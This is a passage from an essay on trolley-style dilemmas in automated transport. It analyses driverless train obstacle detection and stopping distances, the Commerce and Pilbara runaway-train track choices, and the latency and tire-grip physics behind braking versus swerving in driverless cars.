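5. The driving software worked out how to brake. If the object was within 15 meters, or the sensors failed, the system applied the full service brake directly.

The designers chose not to have the software distinguish children from workers in safety vests, since the train would do the same for both. This directly answers the 2006 question of whether a system should take such facts into account. The answer was easy because the train can only brake, so the software doesn't have to choose between tracks.

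The tests did favor workers in another way. Every person-detection test used a mannequin in an adult-size reflective vest, resembling the people the designers expected to find in a railway yard. A child in dark clothes might be much harder to detect.

In a table of software errors, Braakman and colleagues also graded the neural network's possible mistakes by severity. They put failing to detect something that could damage the train in the most serious class. Failing to detect a person also counted as serious, but they noted that it would not affect the integrity of the train. There is a case for this order, since a derailment can kill many passengers, but it is still a judgment about whose safety matters more.

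### Stopping distances

A train that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. Braking at 1 m/s², a train doing 125 km/h (34.7 m/s) needs about 600 meters to stop, and one doing 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) needs about 250 meters.

Braakman and colleagues assumed slightly stronger braking of 1.1 m/s² and allowed one second for the system to react. The computers took a little over 0.4 seconds, and the rest was a margin for the cameras, the network and the brakes. In tests with the train standing still, the stereo camera reliably detected people up to 50 meters away, and a second set of sensors that included a laser scanner did so up to 70 meters away. Only the stereo camera was used when the train was moving.

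The table applies these figures to a person who stays on the track. The values in the last column and the last row come from the same formula but are not in the Dutch results.

| Speed (km/h) | Distance to stop, including reaction (m) | Speed on reaching a person detected at 50 m (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | stops in time |
| 34 | 50 | stops only just in time |
| 40 | 68 | 22 |
| 80 | 247 | 75 |
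| 125 | 583 | 123 |

Braakman and colleagues therefore concluded that the system could protect people at up to 34 km/h in good visibility. With a range of 70 meters, the limit would be about 41 km/h. They give the trial's top speed as 125 km/h in some places and 80 km/h in others, but at either speed the train would have hit the person almost as fast as if it had not braked. At 80 km/h, the warning would have lasted about two seconds.

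They suggested considering a limit of 30 km/h on the rest of the route. The 8 km would then take at least 16 minutes, compared with 9 to 13 minutes, including a stop, in the trial. They also suggested trackside sensors, which could monitor level crossings and curves before a train arrived.

After the engineers fixed some early faults, the train stopped at least 15 meters short of obstacles, and nobody reported that it missed one. It sometimes slowed for people standing safely behind the line on a platform. But the moving tests with the mannequin took place only at 20 km/h in a yard, in daylight and dry weather, and the designers deliberately left out equipment failures and emergencies. A 392 km trial also gives very little evidence of how often people will step in front of a train.

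Haxthausen and colleagues were more optimistic and thought obstacle detection could work reliably at up to 120 km/h. Based on the Dutch braking figures, a train at that speed needs about 540 meters to stop, so it would have to detect a person at roughly eight times the best range in the trial. Better sensors may achieve this on straight track, but no sensor on a train can detect a person hidden by a hillside around a curve.

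A human driver at 125 km/h who notices someone 300 meters ahead can't stop in time either, and railways have always relied mainly on keeping people away from the tracks. The Office of Rail and Road therefore asks for a system at least as good as one with human drivers and signallers, and for driverless trains to detect obstacles farther ahead as they go faster, as far as is reasonably practicable. When a line reopens after more than a day without unattended trains, a train without passengers must check it first. If that train is also unattended, it must go slowly enough to stop for anything it detects, which the regulator expects will normally mean slower than in ordinary service. The regulator evidently accepts that a train in ordinary service may be going too fast to stop for everything in its way.

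### What the remote operator can do

In some of the Dutch tests, a remote driver in Utrecht, 116 km from the line, watched video from the train and could apply the brakes. The driver could take over only after the train had stopped. Taking over worked both when the driver had interrupted a run and when the train had stopped itself because of a fault.

A remote driver can help when a train is stuck or its software cannot interpret a situation, but does little for someone 50 meters in front of a train moving at 80 km/h. The driver would have about two seconds to notice the person over a video link, decide what to do and react. Allen and colleagues had left open when a machine should hand over to a human. The Dutch designers had the machine brake first and a human decide what to do next.

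### Decisions that braking does not settle

Hard braking can injure passengers, especially those who are standing. Each new S-bane train will have room for about 300 standing passengers. Suppose a train at 40 km/h detects someone 50 meters ahead. Under the Dutch assumptions, it brakes at 1.1 m/s² and hits the person at 22 km/h. Braking at 1.6 m/s² would just stop it in time, but more of the standing passengers might fall. This is a trolley-style dilemma, because harder braking moves some of the danger from the person on the track to the passengers. At 80 km/h the dilemma largely disappears, because stopping in time would require braking at about 8.9 m/s², far more than the grip of steel wheels on steel rails allows.

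The Office of Rail and Road says that braking rates should not endanger people and should follow a European standard. A European project has proposed rules for what a train should do when it meets an obstacle. *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (Thiyagarajan, Le Maguet and colleagues, 2023) requires that the train's response to a person on or near the track always protect that person. It also counts a stop as successful only if no passenger is hurt. It does not rank these aims for cases where the train can't achieve both.

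Thiyagarajan and colleagues' rules allow some collisions with obstacles other than people. The train may sound its horn at an animal, and if the software predicts that hitting it would not be serious, the train may continue at under 50 km/h. These rules depend on recognizing what the obstacle is. Thiyagarajan and colleagues concede that an algorithm might mistake a crouching person for an animal or an object, and suggest a more cautious response to anything above a certain size. Elsewhere they use 50 by 50 centimeters as a working definition of an obstacle, but a crouching toddler might be smaller than that.

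It may also be unclear whether the train has hit anything. Thiyagarajan and colleagues would have the train stop after an unusual impact at the front and tell passengers to stay on board. A supervisor would then watch the video from before and after the impact and release the train if it was obviously a false alarm. Otherwise, someone would go to look. A needless stop delays passengers and may tempt them to climb down onto the track, but continuing could leave an injured person behind or derail a damaged train.

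Fire is harder to handle because stopping can be dangerous. A train that stops in a tunnel may trap its passengers in smoke, but continuing to a station brings the fire to the people waiting there. When a passenger sets off an alarm between stations, the Office of Rail and Road has controllers direct the train to the next suitable stopping place, which may be a station, so that the emergency services can reach it. For a fire on the train, the regulator requires an alarm and camera pictures in the control room and an evacuation plan made in advance. If the fire is in a tunnel or station ahead, an unattended train may not enter unless an authorized person has recorded the suspected cause and decided it is safe to pass.

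Thiyagarajan and colleagues consider a fire beside the track. The train can stop before the fire, reverse, or drive past without stopping. If stopping would leave the train right next to the flames, the software refers the choice to an operations manager, and a remote driver can override the automatic driving at any time. Thiyagarajan and colleagues involve a person because of "human decision plasticity". This seems reasonable here because the manager may have information about the firefighters and the track ahead that the train's sensors can't provide, although Allen and colleagues suspected that a similar faith in human flexibility was hubris.

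Stopping can also create another problem if passengers let themselves out. The Office of Rail and Road requires that, if someone opens a door without authorization, the train makes an emergency stop, the power goes off and controllers are warned so that nearby trains can stop. The train may not move again until an authorized person has recorded why the door opened, how the railway dealt with it and that it is safe to continue.

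## Two runaway trains and the choice of track

Rules about when to stop are no use once a train's brakes fail, and the track may then be the only thing anyone can still choose. This happened at Commerce, California, in 2003 and in the Pilbara region of Western Australia in 2018, and investigators later reconstructed both events in detail. In both cases, people in a control room chose the track, and machines only moved the points.

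### Twenty-five minutes in California

On June 20, 2003, a Union Pacific crew left 31 freight cars, most of them loaded with lumber, on a siding at Montclair, east of Los Angeles. Uncoupling the locomotives automatically applied the cars' air brakes. A second crew then released those brakes to start sorting the cars. Nobody had set the handbrakes, and the siding sloped down to the main line.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates rail accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Railroad Accident Brief* (2004) blames both crews for not securing the cars, and Union Pacific for not enforcing its rules. The rules forbade crews to rely on air brakes alone, but supervisors knew that crews at Montclair did. The timeline below comes from that brief, except the entries at 11:44, 11:45 and 11:56, which come from the NTSB's *Update on Union Pacific Rail Accident in Commerce, California*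 (2003).

- 11:33: The second crew's engineer phoned the dispatcher and got her voicemail. He then reached her by emergency radio.
- 11:34: The cars rolled onto the main line.
- 11:40 to 11:42: The corridor manager asked whether to send a locomotive after them. The chief dispatcher told him to wait for the cars to stop.
- 11:44: Police in Pomona called to say that cars were rolling west unattended.
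- 11:45: Union Pacific warned track workers to stand clear.
- 11:47: The chief dispatcher learned that House Track No. 4, a side track at Commerce, was empty.
- 11:50: He decided to send the cars there, saying "there's no place else to go."
- 11:52: A track worker who had seen the cars put their speed at 50 or 60 mph.
- 11:54: A trackside detector reported 86 mph.
- 11:56: An employee warned that there were homes at the near end of House Track No. 4. The assistant dispatcher told the corridor manager that he had to "decide right now."
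- 11:58: The cars derailed.

The chief dispatcher told the corridor manager to wait because he feared that a locomotive chasing the cars would collide with them. The main line ran downhill most of the way to Los Angeles, but nobody in the office knew which way it sloped. The Los Angeles Times' *Runaway Train Jumps Tracks in Commerce* (2003) reported a drop of about 800 feet in nearly 30 miles, an average slope of just over 0.5 percent. The office expected the cars to roll to a stop, and the chief dispatcher had the points at Montclair reset in case they came back. The office didn't know how many cars were loose either. The crew said they had radioed the number, but the dispatcher may have taken off her headset by then to alert her manager.

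Catching the cars with a locomotive was probably not realistic once they left the yard. In the Los Angeles Times' *Rail Yard Was Only Shot to Stop Runaway Train*, the lead NTSB investigator said trying it on the main line "would have been a death wish." The remaining choice was among five routes.

| Route | What the dispatchers believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| A branch line about four miles before Commerce | It crossed another railroad's tracks, used by fast freight and passenger trains | Correct, but the NTSB does not say whether a train was near the crossing |
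| Main track No. 1, straight on | A Metrolink commuter train was about 2 miles beyond Commerce | The commuter train was about 13 miles away |
| Main track No. 2 | A train was in the way | Correct. It had 93 cars, several of them carrying liquefied petroleum gas or chlorine residue |
| Main track No. 3 | A crew was switching cars there | Correct. There was also a fuel storage facility farther on |
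| House Track No. 4 | It was empty, and the runaway cars would probably derail on the railroad's own land | It was empty and the cars did derail, but four of them hit houses |

The speed limit for turning onto House Track No. 4 was 15 mph, so the managers expected a derailment. The chief dispatcher preferred the site because four tracks ran side by side there, which left a wide strip of railroad land for the wreck. If the wreck stayed on that land, nobody would be hurt. The 11:56 warning created a trolley-style dilemma with two minutes to go, because every route now seemed to endanger someone. The two managers replied that they saw no other option. This exchange appears only in the preliminary update, not in the final brief.

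By then it was probably too late to divert the cars onto the branch line. At about 90 mph, the cars would have covered the four miles from the branch to House Track No. 4 in just under three minutes, so they passed the branch at around 11:55. To spare the houses by using the branch, the managers would have had to learn about them a few minutes sooner.

The branch might have been the better choice. Two Union Pacific conductors told the Los Angeles Times that the cars would probably also have derailed on the line to Santa Fe Springs, apparently the same branch, but in a much less populated area. The cars might then never have reached the crossing that worried the dispatchers. The railroad replied, in the Los Angeles Times' *Train's Speed at Issue*, that the Santa Fe Springs yard contained hazardous materials and fuel containers, and the NTSB did not say who was right.

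Twenty-eight of the 31 cars derailed. They destroyed three homes and damaged five, and broken gas and water lines forced about 150 people to leave the area. Thirteen people had minor injuries and nobody died. This was partly luck, since one man carried his pregnant sister out of their home seconds before the cars crushed it.

### Conflicting accounts of the speed

Union Pacific gave two versions of what its dispatchers had known. On the day of the crash, a spokesman said officials knew that the diversion would probably derail the cars, but not that it would send them into houses. The following Monday, officials said the dispatchers had thought the cars were moving slowly enough to take the side track without derailing. They said the dispatchers discovered the real speed only two or three minutes before the crash, when it was too late to change the points back.

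The NTSB's final brief supports the first version, stating that the managers knew the cars would probably derail at that speed. By 11:52 the office had the track worker's estimate, and even 50 mph was more than three times the limit for the side track. The second version is partly true, because the managers at first expected the cars to stop on their own.

Union Pacific later dealt with several of the causes. It gave the dispatchers a chart of the slopes and trained them to read it. It started runaway drills across its network and wrote procedures that require prompt notice to local emergency services. It also fitted derails to storage sidings with a slope of 0.5 percent or more. The main line from Montclair averaged about that slope, so dispatchers applying the same reasoning would not have expected the cars to stop.

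That work was still under way on September 10, 2003, when eight cars loaded with grain rolled out of a yard in Commerce. The Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Told to Get Back on Track* reported that the cars were heading for a Metrolink train about six miles away with more than 300 people on board. A worker climbed onto the cars and stopped them with the handbrakes, so nobody had to choose a track this time.

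### The ore train in the Pilbara

In the early hours of November 5, 2018, a train belonging to the mining company BHP was carrying iron ore toward Port Hedland. It had four locomotives, 268 ore cars and one driver, and it weighed about 42,500 tonnes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the runaway to the way several brake systems worked together. The ATSB's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022) describes these steps:

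1. At 3:38 a.m., a connector came apart in the electric cable that ran along the train. The electronic brakes came on automatically and stopped the train on the steepest slope in that part of the line.
2. Behind the break, the brake controls on each car switched to battery power. They were designed to hold for 60 minutes and then shut down to save the battery, which released the brakes.
3. The train also had ordinary air brakes, which could have held it after that. To apply them, the driver had to move a handle to its emergency position. The driver did not do this, and got down to set the handbrakes by hand.
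4. A maintenance crew came to help but began on the wrong train. Even on the right one, it could not have set enough handbrakes in time.
5. At 4:38 a.m., the electronic brakes let go on most of the cars, and about two minutes later the train rolled away with nobody on board.
6. The automatic train protection system detected the movement and called for the brakes. It could do so only through the electronic system, which no longer controlled most of the cars.

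The driver told investigators that nobody had explained the 60-minute limit. BHP later checked 14 similar faults that had taken more than an hour to fix, including this one, and found that drivers had skipped the same step in nine.

The controllers were in Perth, more than 1,500 km away, as Cranenburgh (2018), in *How mining company BHP remotely derailed a runaway train*, reported. They too expected the train to stop. They set a signal to red so that the protection system would brake the train, but it went past at about 80 km/h. They then expected the climb toward Woodstock to stop it. The train reached 162 km/h, on a line where the limit for loaded trains was 60, and only slowed on the climb before gaining speed again. (An early news report, *Runaway mining train travels 90 kilometres without driver* (2018), gave its top speed as 110 km/h.)

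At about 5:20 a.m., the controllers set a crossover at Turner South to send the train from one track to the other. Six minutes later, the train reached the crossover at 144 km/h and derailed. It had run about 91 km. The derailment wrecked 245 ore cars, two locomotives and about 2 km of track, but hurt nobody.

This choice was much easier than the one at Commerce. Nobody was on the train, and Turner South was about 120 km from Port Hedland. The runaway had already passed one stopped train, and the others ahead of it were farther north. The controllers had told the drivers of all these trains to get out and move away. Derailing the runaway endangered almost nobody, though BHP lost a lot of equipment. It wasn't a trolley-style dilemma by the definition used here, because one option threatened only property.

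The harder question was when to derail the train. Before the controllers acted, it had gone over a public road crossing at about 128 km/h. If the warning lights there start when a train reaches a fixed point, as they do at many crossings, drivers had less than half the warning they would get from a loaded train running at its normal speed limit. The train also ran under two bridges that carried another company's railway, and a derailment there could have damaged them. Derailing the train earlier would have avoided these risks, but the controllers would have had to wreck a train they thought was about to stop.

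### Minutes, false beliefs and warnings

The driver in Foot's trolley case has only an instant to choose, and knows what is on each track. The Commerce dispatchers had 25 minutes from the first call to the crash, and the Pilbara controllers had 40 minutes from the driver's emergency call to the derailment. Both groups spent much of that time waiting for a train that wasn't going to stop. Only the last two minutes at Commerce resembled a split-second choice, and they would have been less rushed if the dispatchers had acted sooner.

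The false beliefs at Commerce also favored House Track No. 4 over the main track. The dispatchers thought the commuter train was much closer than it was, which made the main track look more dangerous. Until 11:56 they apparently didn't know, or hadn't considered, that there were homes beside House Track No. 4, which made that track look safer.

In Thomson's version of the trolley case, the people on the tracks cannot escape. At Commerce, the dispatchers could warn people whichever track they chose. They warned the track workers and the crew of a 53-car train near the points. That crew cleared the points, stopped and got away from the track. But Union Pacific did not tell the police, the fire department or the city. It told state emergency officials at 12:12, after the wreck had been on television.

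A warning might have failed. The police would have had only the eight minutes between the decision and the crash to find the right street, get there and persuade people to leave. Some residents might have been standing outside when the lumber came down. Even so, a phone call would have taken almost no effort, and it is hard to justify sending a runaway train toward people without trying to warn them. The railroad warned its own workers, who were in danger whichever track it chose, but not the residents its choice put in danger.

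BHP made a similar omission, although with less at stake. Its controllers warned BHP's drivers but not the company whose railway crossed the line on the two bridges. The ATSB noted that this company could have kept its trains and staff away if it had known. BHP's agreements with its neighbors covered accidents but did not require it to report a runaway still in progress.

Controllers can also move other trains out of the way. In August 2010, an engineering train broke loose on London's Northern line while another train was towing it, and rolled back south. According to Operations Engineer's *LU launches investigation into engineering train incident on Northern line* (2010), staff sent the runaway down the Charing Cross branch, which they had cleared, and sent passenger trains down the City branch. They also had trains ahead of the runaway skip stations to outrun it. BBC News' *'Flaws' led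 to runaway Northern Line Tube train* reported that the runaway still came within 500 meters of a full train.

The Copenhagen Metro's head of safety had praised automatic trains for this kind of quick rescheduling, and on the Northern line it helped keep passengers away from the runaway.

### What an automated controller would have done

If software had chosen the track at Commerce using the dispatchers' information, it would probably also have picked House Track No. 4, because it was the only clear track there. In the toy model of occupied tracks, one clear track means there is no dilemma. Software might have chosen at 11:34 instead of 11:50, but the cars would have derailed in the same place at the same speed. The extra 16 minutes would have helped only if someone used them to warn the residents or look for another route.

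Software would also probably have had no information about the houses, because signalling equipment records whether there is a train on a track, not who lives beside it. At Commerce, an employee who knew the area provided that information, but too late to change the decision.

A computer would have had an advantage in calculating the cars' speed. One Union Pacific engineer told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't believe the dispatchers could have been unaware of the speed, because there were sensors every couple of miles. Investigators later calculated a top speed of 95 mph from the times when the cars passed successive control points. The railroad therefore probably had the data to estimate the speed while the cars were still rolling, and software could have updated the estimate continuously. With a map of the slopes, software could also have predicted that the cars would not stop, although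 the paper chart that Union Pacific later put on each dispatcher's desk would have worked nearly as well for that.

Correct information about the commuter train would have mattered more. If the runaway had continued past Commerce at 90 mph and the commuter train had stood still, it would have covered 2 miles in 80 seconds and 13 miles in nearly nine minutes. At the longer distance, the commuter train's crew would have had about 17 minutes from the decision at 11:50 to get everyone off, instead of about nine. That weakens the case against the main track, but the runaway would still have headed into the Los Angeles yard and toward a busy junction near downtown. Without knowing what was there, nobody can say whether the main track would have been safer than House Track No. 4.

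The branch line crossed tracks owned by the Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway, so better information about the branch would have had to come from that company. At 90 mph, the runaway would have passed over the crossing in about 17 seconds. If the two companies had shared their trains' positions, a dispatcher or a program could have checked whether the crossing would be clear during that time. With information about the houses beside House Track No. 4 as well, the branch might have looked like the best of the five routes.

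The Pilbara train already had an automated safety system, which failed in a way that fits an argument Allen and colleagues made in 2006. They claimed that the engineers who build the parts of a complex machine may not understand how those parts will interact. The ATSB found that BHP had introduced the electronic brakes and modified the train protection system without working out how they would behave together when something went wrong. The failure does not support the other 2006 claim, about complicated rail networks, because the line was simple, with only two tracks.

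An automated controller in Perth might have waited as long as the human controllers did if its designers had trusted the train protection system as much. To act sooner, it would have needed a rule for deciding that the brakes had failed. It would have been enough to treat any train that passed a red signal and kept gaining speed as a runaway. With that rule, the computer could have alerted the drivers ahead about half an hour sooner. Choosing where to derail the train would have required more, such as a map of nearby homes, roads and bridges, and permission to derail it deliberately.

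### Runaways without a driver on board

No similar choice of track on a fully driverless line seems to have been reported. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a runaway that stops safely may get little publicity. The closest case is a cement train in Tasmania that ran away on September 21, 2018, about six weeks before the one in the Pilbara. The ATSB's *System safety in focus following Devonport cement train runaway and derailment* (2022) explains that a driver was positioning the train by remote control when it stopped responding to commands. A human had been operating it from moment to moment, so it was not driverless in the sense used here.

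According to Bulk Handling Review's *Cement train forced to derail in Tasmania*, the control center of TasRail, the operator, warned the police that a runaway was coming and diverted the train onto a dead-end siding with a permanent derail. One locomotive and seven wagons derailed, and two bystanders had minor injuries. Union Pacific's controllers had not warned the police. TasRail's controllers also had a siding already equipped to derail a train, although it was close enough to the public that people still got hurt.

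## What a car can still do in the last second

Unlike a runaway train, a car in a trolley-style dilemma nearly always has working brakes, and it can also steer. But it may have only a second to act, and detecting a person takes part of that second.

### From the camera to the brakes

Before a driverless car slows down for a person, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) record the scene.
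2. Neural networks pick out objects and classify them, for example as pedestrians or vehicles.
3. The software tracks each object over several images and predicts where it will go.
4. A planner computes a trajectory, which is the path and speed that the car plans for the next few seconds.
5. A controller turns the trajectory into commands, and the brakes or steering respond.

In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) timed the first four steps on a computer that Sony Honda Mobility developed for production cars. The cameras took an image every 33 milliseconds, and the lidar completed a scan every 50 milliseconds. Each program in the main chain had up to 100 milliseconds to finish. Since the programs run one after another, a trajectory was ready on average 296 milliseconds after the camera shutter. The brakes and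 steering then needed more time to respond.

Other delays can add to this. A single image may be a false alarm, so software often waits for several before it treats an object as real. *Zhuyi* (2022), a model of how much delay a driverless car can tolerate, counts this wait separately from processing time. Heavy traffic also slows the software. In *COLA* (2023), an analysis of Level 4 systems, it made prediction take up to 1.5 times as long and planning 1.8 times. Steering has its own lag, which *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimates at about 270 milliseconds for one remotely driven car. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 meters in a tenth of a second.

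Emergency braking in ordinary cars is much slower. Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, tested ten production cars with a pedestrian dummy that came out from behind a fence. The cars took a median of 1.17 seconds to reach full braking after half the dummy became visible. In 12 of the 207 tests, all with the same two cars, the system didn't brake at all. These systems assist a human driver and may wait until hard braking is clearly necessary, so a driverless car should do better. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) gives 277 milliseconds for the software of a driverless racing car, against 600 to 700 for a typical human driver.

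A one-second delay is too long even for ordinary driving. In simulations reported in *SWIFT* (2026), a driving system successfully completed about 52 percent of its routes when its commands took effect a tenth of a second late, but less than 1 percent when they took effect a second late.

### Twelve meters at 50 km/h

Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a person appears 12 meters ahead and stays there. The car can brake at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. If it starts from speed *v* at distance *d* and brakes at rate *a* after a delay *t*, it hits the person at √(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*)).

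With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car covers 2.8 meters before braking and hits the person at 24 km/h. With a delay of one second, it reaches the person after 0.86 seconds, before it starts to brake, and hits them at 50 km/h.

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) gives formulas for a pedestrian's risk of injury in such impacts, based on 202 American crashes between 2015 and 2022. The table applies the formulas to an adult of average age hit by a vehicle of average height. Its figures may be off by a few percentage points because the published coefficients are rounded.

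| Delay before full braking (s) | Speed at impact (km/h) | Chance of serious injury or death | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 16% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 29% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 50 | 55% | 8% |

The first row is optimistic, since the Sony Honda computer needed almost 0.3 seconds just to produce a trajectory.

A pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with speed. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where Monfort and Mueller work, puts that risk at 1 percent at 32 km/h, 19 percent at 56 km/h and more than 80 percent at 80 km/h. Between 24 and 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rises from 9 to 52 percent for a car of median height, but from 11 to about 91 percent for a pickup truck. The sample was small, and Monfort and Mueller used national statistics to correct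 for its excess of severe crashes.

Swerving instead would not avoid the collision. To clear a person in the middle of its path, the car has to move about 2 meters sideways. At a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², that takes √(2 × 2/6), or about 0.8 seconds, during which the car travels about 11 meters forward. Adding the 0.2-second delay makes 14 meters, but the person is only 12 meters away. By then the car has moved only 1.3 meters to the side, and it hits the person without having slowed down.

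A car that swerves hard to avoid something also needs room to stop moving sideways. By the time it has moved 2 meters to the side, it is going sideways at almost 5 m/s. Steering back equally hard takes another 2 meters, so the car ends up 4 meters to the side, which is more than the width of most traffic lanes.

### How braking and steering share the tires' grip

A car can brake and steer at once, but both depend on the same four tires. If *a*ₓ is the braking and *a*ᵧ the sideways acceleration, the limit is roughly

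*a*ₓ² + *a*ᵧ² ≤ (*μg*)²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tire and road. Beyond this limit the tires slide. Suppose *μg* is 8 m/s², so that braking at 8 uses all the grip. Steering at 6 m/s² then leaves √(64 − 36), or 5.3 m/s², for braking.

In the 12-meter example, braking and steering together works better than steering alone, because slowing down gives the car more time to move sideways. The car moves 1.8 meters to the side. But if it had to move 2 meters to miss the person, it would fall 20 centimeters short and hit them at about 39 km/h. The risk of serious injury would then be about 31 percent, compared with 10 percent if the car had braked in a straight line.

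Because the formula adds squares, a car that uses a tenth of its grip for steering keeps 99.5 percent of its braking force. A slippery road affects braking more than steering. Halving the grip doubles the braking distance but increases the time needed to move 2 meters sideways by only about 41 percent, as long as the car doesn't skid.

### Davnall's case for braking in a straight line

The philosopher Rebecca Davnall thinks the physics of tires removes the dilemma in most cases. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), she considers a properly serviced car that will hit something whether or not it swerves, when neither possible obstacle is another vehicle on the road. She argues that such a car should always brake as hard as it can in a straight line.

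Davnall's first premise is that any grip a car uses for steering is unavailable for braking. The danger comes mainly from the car's momentum, so the best thing it can do is lose speed. If the car needs more grip than its tires can provide, they slide, and sliding tires usually grip less than rolling ones. The car may then spin and hit something with its side. Davnall cites figures that put a driver's risk of death at 3 percent in a frontal impact at 30 mph and 25 percent when something strikes the side of the car at that speed.

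Swerving is so much riskier that only a very large difference between the people in the two paths could justify it, and the car would need information about that difference. Davnall's second premise is that the car can't get this information without creating worse risks.

She adds that designers need one policy for a whole production run, and that other road users can predict a car that stays in its lane and brakes. She quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, who said in 2016 that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

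At higher speeds, a car can avoid some things within its stopping distance without steering sharply. Davnall assumes it can't, and she is right at 12 meters and 50 km/h. But suppose the car is doing 100 km/h and the person is 50 meters ahead. With a 0.2-second delay, the car needs 54 meters to stop, so if it brakes in a straight line, it hits the person at 28 km/h, with about a one in seven chance of serious injury. If it also steers with a sideways acceleration of only 0.7 m/s², it will be more than 2 meters to the side by the time it reaches the person. Steering this gently uses less than a tenth of the car's grip and reduces its braking by less than half a percent.

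If the next lane is empty, the car should obviously steer into it. Davnall's dilemma excludes this case, because both of her options end in a collision. But she also says there is no good reason to think a car should ever prefer to swerve when its own motion is the main danger. Even for an empty car on a flat, straight road with flat verges, she doubts that the car could rule out a hidden ditch, a bump or a patch of poor grip. That is a good reason not to leave the road, but a weaker reason not to enter an empty lane, which the car has to monitor anyway. Davnall does note, however, that checking a lane for oncoming traffic requires longer-range sensors.

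### Tests of emergency steering

Engineers have found that steering often helps. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 1,880 simulations of a T-junction with varying speeds, warning times and road friction. Steering strategies avoided 81 percent of the collisions and cut the mean impact speed from 18.9 km/h with braking alone to 9.0 km/h. These results count against Davnall's claim about grip, but not against her worry that startled pedestrians will jump into the path of the swerve.

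A swerve can also work later than the 12-meter example suggests. In a simulation in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022), the latest maneuver that could avoid a crossing pedestrian began 0.42 seconds before the car would have hit them. At 6 m/s², a car moves only about half a meter sideways in that time, so the pedestrian was probably near the edge of its path. In tests of the real vehicle, braking the wheels separately moved it sideways sooner than steering did, because the steering was slower to respond.

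In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) used a real car to test a system that estimates the risk of each maneuver and picks the least risky one. They found that steering could avoid some collisions that emergency braking could not. But they kept the car in its lane, in line with regulation, and limited how fast it could turn so that a human could still take control. These limits rule out most of the swerves in the philosophers' examples.

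Tolksdorf and colleagues see an advantage in steering even when a collision is unavoidable, because it can make the pedestrian hit the side of the car instead of the front. Davnall treats side impacts as a danger, partly because she also considers the car's occupants and solid obstacles. The evidence on pedestrians is mixed. According to *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025), steering during an impact puts more sideways force on the head, which may affect how severe the injury is.

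Carmakers already sell a limited form of emergency steering. Kia's *Emergency Steering (Driver steering assist)* describes a system that helps once the driver starts to steer, at about 40 to 85 km/h and only if there is enough room. The system covers pedestrians moving in the same direction as the car or toward it, but not someone who steps into the road from the side.

A designer can keep Davnall's rule for the cases where it works best. One algorithm in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) steers only if braking can't prevent the collision. If steering can't prevent it either, the car brakes to reduce the impact speed as much as possible. The designer must still decide what counts as a successful swerve when somebody else is standing in the way.

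In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) argues that a car should not swerve unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He bases this on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed, and thinks it holds even if one should divert the trolley in the standard case. Lawlor explicitly allows the car to swerve when it can avoid hitting anyone else, so he and Davnall disagree about the empty lane but agree when there is a person on each side. His condition has to allow some risk, though, since hardly any swerve at 100 km/h is free of risk to others.

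Davnall is less confident when other vehicles are involved. If a truck is coming head-on, stopping does little to protect the people in the car. If a truck is following too closely, braking hard for a loose tarpaulin could cause a worse crash than hitting the tarpaulin. She still thinks hard braking is a reasonable general policy, but admits her justification is incomplete.

### What a car can know about the people ahead

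Even when a swerve is physically possible, a car can't choose between people without knowing something about them. To avoid a collision, it only needs to know that something occupies a patch of road, but counting people is harder. Davnall points out that a car's sensors view a crowd from the side, so the people in front hide the people behind. If the sensors detect three people in the road and two on the sidewalk, there might actually be four on the sidewalk.

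A car that has watched a crowd for several seconds from changing angles could do better, but it can't do this when a person steps out from behind a van. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that such obstructions leave the car uncertain where the pedestrian is going and even whether there is one. A correct count could also be out of date by the time of impact, because children who run into the road may jump back or scatter.

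A car's sensors reveal little about who people are. Davnall uses Fiona Woollard's example of three drunken pedestrians stumbling into the road. Sensors may detect the stumbling, but illness or disability could also cause it. To learn about a person's health or criminal record, the car would need access to databases. It could not wait for an emergency to consult them, so every car would have to keep collecting information about everyone nearby. Davnall objects to this as a massive breach of privacy and expects wealthier pedestrians to find ways to deceive the system.

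Age is a more difficult case because it affects how much harm a collision does. Monfort and Mueller's formulas put the risk of death from an impact at 50 km/h at about 5 percent for a 25-year-old and 22 percent for an 80-year-old, although their evidence for an effect of age is weaker for deaths than for serious injuries. A car can roughly estimate age from camera images, but clothing and posture make the estimate unreliable. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16, so their formulas don't cover the child that Allen, Wallach and Smit put on one of their tracks.

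### Where a choice between victims could exist

A car has a choice between victims only if it is too close to stop, it has enough distance to swerve around the person ahead, and somebody else is in the space it would need. The table shows the distances that satisfy the first two conditions. It assumes the same 0.2-second delay and dry road, and a 2-meter swerve at 6 m/s² with the remaining grip used for braking. The last two columns show the worst case within each range if the car brakes in a straight line instead.

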